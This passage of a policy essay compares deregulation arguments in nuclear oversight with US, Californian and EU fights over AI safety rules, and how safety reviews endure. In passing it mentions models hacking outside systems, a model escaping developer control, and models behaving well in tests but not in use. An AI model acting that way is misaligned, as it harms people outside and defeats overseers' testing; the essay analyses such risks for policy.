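The NRC seems to agree. In 2021 it rejected petitions to abandon the model, and its proposed radiation rule of July 2026 would keep it, according to the American Institute of Physics. The agency instead proposed to drop ALARA, a principle that follows from the model and requires plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already within the limits. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the new rule would require stricter precautions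 only as doses approach the limits. The maximum doses for workers and the public would stay the same, but the NRC would raise its separate, lower limits on doses from a plant's routine releases, according to *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026).

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said that the proposed change to the agency's "as low as reasonably achievable" rule for radiation exposure would remove ambiguity without lowering the standard of safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the agency, said in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the change would endanger workers and nearby communities. Existing plants would not have to change anything, so doses might hardly move. The NRC expects to save all users of radiation, including hospitals and laboratories, about $9.5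 million a year, according to *NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable" standard*. That is a tiny fraction of what one reactor costs, so the change is unlikely to decide whether companies build new ones.

### Which rules were final by the deadline

NRC officials said in March 2026 that they were on target to finish the rules by November 23, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, Nieh expected the work to continue "well into next year," Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. The agency had finished several procedural rules by the deadline, but most of the larger ones were still proposals. The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated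 on September 1.

| Rule | What it does | Status on November 23, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft impact | Sets a conditional expiry date for the requirement that affected the AP1000 | Final |
| Fees | Caps some of the fees that applicants pay | Final |
| Contested hearings | Starts hearings during the staff's review, to finish most within about a year | Final |
| Designs tested by other departments | Lets applicants reuse government test data | Final |
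| Advisory committee | Narrows the committee's reviews | Issued, open to comment |
| Microreactors | Creates a quicker route for very small reactors | Proposed, planned for January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | Narrows their scope | Proposed, planned for February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Drops ALARA | Proposed, planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Loosens many requirements, including those for emergency planning zones | Proposed, planned for February 2027 |

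In March 2026 the NRC also finished Part 53, a new licensing route for advanced reactors, nearly two years early. Congress had required it before Trump's order.

One of the finished rules is milder than the order, in which Trump wanted the NRC to stop revisiting risks that the Energy or Defense Department had already addressed when testing a reactor. Under the final rule, an applicant can submit data from those tests but must still show that its reactor meets every NRC requirement and explain how it differs from the one tested. The agency received 136 comments and clarified the applicant's duties in response, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

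### What the NRC has licensed

Reviews have become faster. The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026. The first went to TerraPower for its plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming. In September the agency approved a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). In November it approved four gas-cooled reactors at the chemical company Dow's Long Mott site in Texas.

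Nieh said that the NRC had issued the Long Mott permit on its 18-month schedule. Dow's subsidiary had applied in March 2025, about 19 months before it received the permit, so whether the NRC met the schedule depends on when the count starts. The difference is small, but an agency under a deadline has a reason to take longer to accept an application if that time doesn't count.

These permits only allow construction, while the order's 18-month limit also covers permission to operate. Each company still needs an operating license, and the NRC examines the final design at that stage. Dow has not decided whether to build, and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned utility behind Clinch River, has not announced a construction date, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) and its earlier report on Clinch River.

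The NRC has also moved faster on older plants. In a review of the order's first year, the NRC (2026) reported that it had renewed the licenses of 18 reactors, including those at one plant in under 12 months. It also let the closed Palisades plant in Michigan return to operation, a first for a decommissioning American plant. These decisions could produce benefits much sooner than new designs, because the plants already exist and have long operating records.

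It is hard to tell how much of the speed came from the order. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties, Congress had already told the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Clay Sell, who runs X-energy, the designer of the Long Mott reactors, credited the agency's work and reforms that Congress had required over the previous six years. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Nuclear News that the orders had sped up changes already under way.

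### The NRC's independence

In June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner he had first appointed in 2020. The law that created the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had given no such cause.

The NRC must also send its draft rules to the White House budget office for approval, under an earlier order that covers independent agencies generally. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September 2026 that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly for this reason. Nieh rejected the charge, telling Reuters that the agency follows the administration's general policies but makes its own decisions, and that it would spend more than 18 months on a license if safety required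 it.

White House review can also slow the agency down. By September 1 the budget office had held one minor rule, on the use of credit ratings, for 358 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

Some people who want faster licensing share the concerns about the NRC's independence. Patrick White of the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that supports nuclear power, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the NRC no longer published all of its commissioners' votes. He said he trusted the agency but wanted to be able to check. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade group, argued that efficiency often improves safety by keeping reviewers focused on the most important risks. That is plausible, though the oversight system that rated Davis-Besse green was based on the same reasoning.

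### What we can't know yet

Nobody can yet judge the results of Executive Order 14300. Most of its larger rules are not final, and none of the reactors the NRC has permitted since the order was issued are running.

Even after the rules take effect, the accident record will provide very little evidence about their safety for a long time. The NRC's benchmark for a reactor is a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. If all 95 reactors were exactly at that level, the chance of ten years without core damage would be about 91 percent. If looser oversight doubled the risk at every reactor, the chance would still be about 83 percent. A decade without core damage would therefore be weak evidence that the changes were safe, just as the 737 MAX's first accident-free months were weak evidence that the plane was safe.

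Near misses and inspection findings would give an earlier warning than accidents because they are much more common. But the NRC has adjusted its inspections to reflect what it considers good industry performance, so a fall in reported problems may only mean that inspectors are looking less often.

Supporters' promises are easier to check. Trump aims to expand U.S. nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 gigawatts by 2050, but permits don't add capacity until the reactors are built. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision on its Long Mott project in 2027.

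## How have these arguments been used against AI oversight, and what followed?

Aircraft makers, drug companies and reactor owners campaigned to loosen existing reviews, but governments had hardly any review of AI models, so most of the disputes since 2023 have been about whether to create one. Opponents used the same three arguments, and relied most on the claim that rules would make America lose its lead over China.

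One of the first calls for a review of AI models came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which would have had to pass it. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. That October, President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, though they did not need its approval to release a model. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring such approval would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

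### California's veto, September 2024

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers of advanced models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, but the state would not have tested the models itself.

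OpenAI used the competitor argument against SB 1047. It warned that the bill would drive engineers out of California, and said the federal government should make the rules because national security was at stake. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* names the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the bill's critics. She argued that it would hurt academics and small developers who build on large companies' models.

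Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 and gave his reasons in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public, but he would not accept a law that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He also objected that a bill aimed only at large, expensive models could give people a false sense of security.

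This is a more careful no-evidence argument than most. Newsom accepted that the danger was real but disputed whether anyone had shown which models were dangerous. Training cost is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, since a cheap model can later match an expensive one. The argument's weakness is that the companies held much of the evidence he wanted, and the bill would have made them hand over some of it. Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable".

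Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, to study the question. They reported in June 2025, and that September he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It is a weaker law, without the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The call for more research led to a law in one year in California, whereas in the beryllium dispute it delayed a rule for years.

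### The repeal of Biden's order and the Paris speech, early 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a new order, which the law firm WilmerHale described as an effort to reduce regulatory burdens and promote innovation. The repeal was a small rollback because it ended a duty to report, and developers could still test their models as much as they chose. Trump's stated reason was American leadership in AI, but he did not say how much the reports had slowed anyone down.

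Vice President JD Vance made the case at more length on February 11, at an international AI summit in Paris. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, remarks that Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press reported as a rebuke to Europe. He said the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. When a dominant company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. But near the end he acknowledged that safety concerns mattered, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*.

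Supporters welcomed Vance's speech as a defense of "permissionless innovation", the phrase R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* used to praise it. The term means that companies may launch products without getting permission first, as most already do. The approach works badly when a company cannot undo a mistake.

### Two attempts to override the states, 2025

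In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not compete with China while following fifty different sets of rules. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

The argument about fifty rulebooks has some force. A company that must satisfy many states pays for the same work several times, and one national standard would save money without weakening oversight. But Congress had no national standard to offer. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly opposed the ban. In a later essay, quoted at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objected that the ban's backers had tried to stop state regulation without passing any federal law. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, called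 that attempt absurd, though he would let Congress override states on ordinary matters such as labeling AI content.

In December 2025, five months after the Senate almost unanimously rejected a ban on state AI laws, Trump tried again to limit them, this time by executive order. A president can't repeal a state's law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. He again argued that American companies needed freedom from such rules to win the AI race.

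### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to a safety review. It lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and requires a provider to manage the risks, document the system and have it assessed for compliance with the law before selling it. In most cases the provider does this assessment itself. These duties were due to apply from August 2026.

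In July 2025 executives at more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act, saying that complex rules endangered Europe's ability to compete. The European Commission at first refused, but in November 2025 it proposed a delay. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

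The competitor argument was only part of the reason for the delay. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were also late, and companies can't prepare properly for a review without them. Waiting for the standards may produce a better review, but it also gives companies more time to lobby for a weaker one. Meanwhile, people turned down for a job or a loan by a faulty system go without the review's protection.

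### Company promises with an exit

Companies also wrote the competitor argument into their own rules. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will put in place. Anthropic's October 2024 revision added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms the danger has changed, announces the adjustment and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

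The argument is about added risk. If criminals can already get help from a careless company's model, a careful company that blocks the same requests prevents little harm and loses customers. This holds for misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model will pick the one with the weakest safeguards.

The argument for relaxing safeguards after a rival's release fails for accidents. Suppose two companies each have a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster by itself, for instance by escaping its developer's control. One company's carelessness does nothing to make the other's model safer, and together they create a risk of about 2 percent. Clauses that allow companies to relax their safeguards can also set off a chain, because if one company does so after a rival's release, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI must announce any such change, which offers some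 protection because outsiders at least learn of it.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its 2023 promise not to train a more capable model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Companies had made all these commitments voluntarily, so they could loosen them without anyone's permission.

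### A testing order canceled and revived, spring 2026

In April 2026, although no law required it to wait, Anthropic decided not to publicly release Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It let a limited group of organizations use the model first so that they could repair their own systems.

The White House then prepared an order under which the government would test such models. On May 21 Trump called off the signing a few hours before it was due. In a clip published with PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026), he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Fortune (2026) reported that technology billionaires had lobbied him against the order, although much of his political movement favored regulating AI.

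He signed a revised version on June 2, this time without a ceremony. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, compares the two texts. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains how the program works. National security agencies run classified tests to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered". A developer may then offer a covered model to the government before release, and the two can choose partners, such as hospital or bank operators, to use it early and strengthen their defenses. The developer decides when to release the model, whatever the tests find.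 Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause in which Trump also ruled out using the program to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. Unlike aircraft certification, the program is not a safety review that a developer has to pass.

Amodei later wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a hold delays only the release and rivals don't react, a 14-day window would use up 4 to 8 percent of a lead of that size, a 30-day window 8 to 16 percent, and a 90-day window 25 to 50 percent. Trump's worry about the longer window was therefore reasonable if all development had waited for the tests or if the lead depended on release dates, but it was much less reasonable as an objection to any window at all.

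Making the program voluntary also creates a competitive problem among American companies. Amodei said the leading ones were only a few months apart, so a company that waits 30 days while an American rival does not can lose a good part of its lead. A rule that applied to all of them would prevent this.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use its Mythos or Fable models. The letter relied on export control law, which is usually applied to weapons and advanced machinery. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as unprecedented.

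Anthropic had released Fable 5, a limited version of the more powerful Mythos 5, to the public that same week. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company shut off both models for everyone late that Friday. It probably had little choice, since it would have had to check every user's nationality to keep serving Americans. Officials first let Anthropic supply the models to a few trusted partners. On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement altogether, and Fable 5 could return (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

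Critics of regulation can fairly cite this case because a government official stopped a product overnight, without a public standard for what the company had to fix. Anthropic said it disagreed with how the government had handled the matter, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. But it did not ask the government to give up the power to stop releases. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

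The government intervened even though there was no formal review. When officials became worried, they used a law written for another purpose, and Anthropic got less warning and fewer rights than an airliner maker or a drug company would have had. The shutdown also did the company more harm than a 30-day test before release would have, because customers were already using Fable 5.

### The companies' accord, September 2026

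In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Trump had used the same premise in May to conclude that America should not slow down, whereas the employees concluded that everyone needed a way to slow down together.

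On September 29 the White House announced a more modest measure, a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". Six companies signed it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

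The accord gives companies more freedom than delegation gave Boeing, because the FAA could still take work back or refuse a certificate. Companies now oversee themselves, and no agency can withhold approval if they do it badly. The outside evaluators could still help if companies give them real access and let them publish what they find.

The accord followed what Basu called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. By then, it was hard to argue that harm from advanced AI was only conjecture, and the administration based its case on the race with China and the technology's benefits.

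### Anthropic's six-week pause

On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic proposed principles for a federal law, including mandatory tests by the government or testers it licenses. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its files. In a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

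The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated that the six-week pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the pause's length. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thought the model slightly understated the effect. The estimated delay is short because researchers would keep working during the pause and have better methods to use when pretraining starts.

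Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new model to help develop the next. This may matter more than the pause, because AI increasingly speeds up AI research and a wait that applies to every new model slows that research repeatedly. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. For the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants required by law, the estimated delays were about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

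Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate when AI would far surpass people at everything. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed that point by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They attributed the modest effect to researchers continuing to work with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

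If they are roughly right, a short wait would do the leader little harm, which weakens the competitor argument against waiting. But Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these measures provides nearly that much time. Their main value may be practice, along with whatever Anthropic's staff manage to fix in the six weeks.

### Both sides cite China

Amodei supports slowing down but not stopping, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His company, Anthropic, makes the same argument about computer chips. In an essay on the United States and China in 2028, it argues that democracies have a large lead in computing power and should avoid helping China catch up. Testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the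 gap.

If that is correct, the race depends mostly on chips, and a government that fears losing can do more through chip policy than by loosening its safety tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the proposed safety rules would reduce it by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, to about 9.8-fold. The estimate is rough and comes from a writer who favors such rules. It also applies better to rules that use up staff and computing power than to rules that cause delays, since a 90-day hold would take none of a company's chips but might still take a quarter of its lead.

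Lifland thinks Amodei has underestimated the problem. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would have to agree to slow down together. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible. They disagree more about how long it takes to make advanced AI safe than about China's intentions. If one year of caution is enough, a country can use part of its lead for it, but if ten are needed, the lead is too short and the competitor argument becomes a reason for a treaty.

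### Do safety rules favor the companies that ask for them?

Vance's suspicion of large companies makes economic sense. If a review costs each developer $10 million for testing, staff and lawyers, a company that spends $2 billion on a model pays an extra 0.5 percent, while one that spends $50 million pays an extra 20 percent. The large company may gain from the review if the small one gives up.

The companies calling for rules also have a lot to gain. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Warnings about a product's power are also a kind of advertisement for it. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the pause. We can't tell from one morning's trading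 why investors bought, but they evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

A legislature can avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers, as California tried to do with its $100 million threshold. Newsom then objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which could also be dangerous. Critics are right that supporters of a review have to choose between burdening some small companies and missing some dangerous models, though the government could pay for testing small developers' models.

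The behavior of the large companies also counts against the charge that licensing mainly benefits incumbents. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and technology billionaires helped to stop the May 2026 order. Anthropic was an exception, and it lost two products for 18 days to the kind of government intervention it wanted to put on a legal footing. Large companies seem to prefer voluntary rules, which place little burden on them and still let them say that someone is checking. The incumbent argument may therefore apply better to the September accord than to a binding review.

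A self-interested proposal can still be a good one. Drug companies lobby for the fee law because they profit from faster reviews, but faster reviews also benefit patients. It is more useful to check how a rule is designed than why a company supports it, particularly who pays, who is exempt and whether the company proposing it would have to change anything.

### Which predictions can be checked?

Opponents of AI oversight won most of these fights, so their predictions usually couldn't be tested. If a bill never takes effect, no one can find out whether it would have driven companies out of California. Opponents have also seldom given a figure, such as how many months of delay a rule would cause, that someone could compare with the outcome.

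| Step | Prediction | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers would leave California | Nobody can test this. OpenAI and Anthropic have stayed under the milder law of 2025 |
| Ten-year ban on state rules, rejected in 2025 | State rules would cost America its lead | States kept their laws, and Amodei still described an American lead in November 2026 |
| Europe's high-risk duties, delayed | Relief would help European companies compete | Too early to tell, as the duties would only have begun in August 2026 |
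| Testing order, canceled in May 2026 | Testing would get in the way of the American lead | A voluntary version began in June, and no public figures show how long it has held models back |

The rejected ban on state AI laws is the closest thing to a test of these arguments, because the opponents of regulation lost. The disaster they warned of has not happened in the 17 months since. This is only weak evidence against their arguments, because few states had passed demanding laws on frontier models, and Trump's December order may have discouraged others from doing so.

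Anthropic's shutdown also unintentionally tested how an interruption affects a leading AI developer. The company's best models were offline for 18 days, yet Basu reported that by late September its leaked prospectus for selling shares to the public described a path to a value above $2 trillion. One short interruption evidently did not ruin the company, though its customers may have had no reason to expect another.

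Supporters of oversight have also made untested predictions. They warned that voluntary promises would fail, and the incidents of 2026 are consistent with that, but nobody has shown that a review before release would have caught the faults behind them. Some of those faults may have appeared only after months of use, like the side effects of Vioxx. To find out, an outsider would need to know how many models developers offered for testing, how long each wait was, and what the testers found that the companies had missed. The government's tests are classified, so the program most likely to produce this information may never publish it.

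## What makes a safety review last, and does AI oversight have it?

Safety reviews of aircraft, drugs and reactors have survived decades of campaigns against them, though often in weaker forms. The US government's first reporting rule for frontier AI models lasted less than 15 months. Before asking why the older reviews lasted, we need to know how much AI resembles the industries they cover.

### How AI differs from aircraft, drugs and reactors

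Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, has also considered with Ezell whether a review like the FDA's would suit AI (*An FDA for AI?*, 2024). They describe "approval regulation" as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this works for drugs because regulators know what the product is, who makes it, what is likely to go wrong and whether the company has run its tests. These things are less clear for AI.

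A drug stays the same molecule, so reviewers can pool the experience of thousands of patients who have taken it. An AI model keeps changing, because its developer can train it further after release and customers can connect it to new tools. Each change may create risks that nobody tested for, and a regulator has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Developers also replace models within months, too soon to build up the kind of record that let analysts compare the 737 MAX with older 737s. If a company releases a model every six months, a ten-month review of one model would end after the next one was due. Reviewers would have to work much faster, or approve a company's methods instead of each model, much as the FAA's production certificate covers a factory.

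AI also lacks agreed pass marks like the FDA's limit for drug trials or the NRC's benchmark for core damage. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk may be the most important obstacle to approving AI models the same way. Testers often use red-teaming, trying to make a model misbehave, but they find only the failures they think to look for. Stress tests of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the same weakness before the 2008 financial crisis, because they did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

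The lack of pass marks also hurts companies. The American government held back AI models in 2026, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". A company whose drug fails a trial at least knows what the trial had to show.

The FDA approves a drug for particular diseases and can weigh its side effects against what those patients gain. A general-purpose model may help both a doctor and a hacker, so a single safety decision has to cover very different uses. Companies that build products on a model know more about how people will use it, but they often lack the access and expertise to test it properly.

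A failed drug usually stays on a shelf, and few people would want to steal it. Someone may steal an AI model before its release, though, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A review just before release may therefore come too late, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether developers should also need government approval for some of their work, such as large training runs.

They also warn that training may encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in use. Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize a laboratory emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model could learn such a habit without anyone intending it. Testers can similarly compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use.

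In some ways AI is easier to review. Testers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times in a day without endangering a patient. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and the computing power they need is hard to hide, so a regulator could probably find out who is training one. That would change if training became much cheaper.

Overall, the older industries provide better evidence about regulators than about tests. An understaffed agency will examine less, whatever the product, but the number of lives that drug trials have saved doesn't help anyone estimate how many an AI test would save.

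### Can a light rule grow into a review?

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They point out that in 1906 Congress gave the government power only to inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, while scientists developed the statistics and clinical trials that the FDA now relies on. Regulators could similarly use reporting rules for AI to learn how to define and measure its risks.

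Weak rules do not always drive out strict ones, either. European countries long had looser drug standards than the United States, but they moved toward the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter.

The FDA's review also took most of a century to develop, and Congress took some of the biggest steps after disasters. The agency still struggles to enforce its own conditions. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI harms might be hard to recover from, which is a reason to start with stricter rules. *Certified Safe* (2024), which favors approval regulation for frontier AI, sets out steps that governments should take before they impose it.

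### Why some reforms survive

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studies what happens to reforms after they become law. According to Brown University, his book *Reforms at Risk* covers changes to taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation and several other fields. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he said that passing a law is only the start of the struggle over it, because its opponents regroup and its supporters eventually leave office.

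He cited a study that found a new government program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two fifths of programs would change or end within a decade. Programs that get through those years are much more likely to continue unchanged.

Patashnik also warned that a policy is less likely to last if it spreads its benefits thinly but imposes large, early costs on a few groups. Safety reviews fit this description, since the people they save rarely know they were saved.

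A policy lasts longer if it gives people a stake in keeping it, especially companies that have made investments they could not easily reverse. Drug companies have built departments to deal with the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell add that these companies earn more from their newest drugs than from older ones, so they nearly always have another application coming and a reason to keep the agency's trust. An established company may also like a review because it keeps smaller rivals out, which makes the review more durable but doesn't benefit patients.

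Opponents can weaken a law without repealing it. They can cut a program's resources or pass new policies that make the old one pointless, as Patashnik and Zelizer describe in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*. Even a law's supporters may do this. Congress simplified the tax code in 1986, when George H. W. Bush was vice president, and as president he pushed for new corporate tax breaks that undermined the reform.

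### A basis in statute

A president can end an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Repealing a statute requires majorities in both houses of Congress and usually the support of 60 senators. The statutory requirement that drug companies prove their products work has survived since 1962, despite Peltzman's criticism and decades of complaints about the drug lag.

According to research that Patashnik cited, Congress is more likely to repeal a law that one party passed alone than a law both parties supported, even if both laws received the same number of votes. A party that opposed a bill from the start may still be angry about it when it returns to power.

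### Secure funding

A legislature that doesn't want to be blamed for repealing a safety review can cut the review's budget instead. The drug review fees that Congress authorized in 1992 made this harder, because the companies that pay them also lobby Congress to renew them.

This is what Patashnik means by giving people a stake in a policy, but it also gives the FDA a reason to please the companies it depends on for its budget. The industry negotiates the terms with the agency before each renewal. Funding the review from taxes would avoid that problem, but the review would then compete with everything else the government pays for. The best compromise may be a fee that the law fixes for a long period, so that companies cannot bargain over it while their products are under review.

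### Protecting officials from dismissal

Congress designed several regulatory commissions, including the NRC, so that a president could remove their members only for specific failings such as neglect of duty. Members who can't be fired for unpopular decisions have less reason to avoid them.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Trump had dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the Court had upheld the FTC's protection in 1935 because it found that the commission did not use executive power. The majority now found that writing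 rules, enforcing them and judging cases are all uses of executive power, so the officials who do these things must answer to the president.

Supporters of the ruling see it as democratic because voters elect the president and can hold the president responsible for an agency's decisions, but cannot remove a commissioner. Slaughter argued that independence lets a commission base its decisions on the facts. A president can now dismiss commissioners from the other party and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC, according to WYSU's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

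The ruling's effect on safety agencies is not completely settled. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) already describes the NRC as an ordinary agency under the president's control. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious. It notes that the Court ruled only on the FTC, but that similar protections at dozens of agencies now look precarious. On the same day, the Court kept the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal, citing a long tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics. No such tradition exists for AI, so Congress probably could not give members of an AI commission this protection today.

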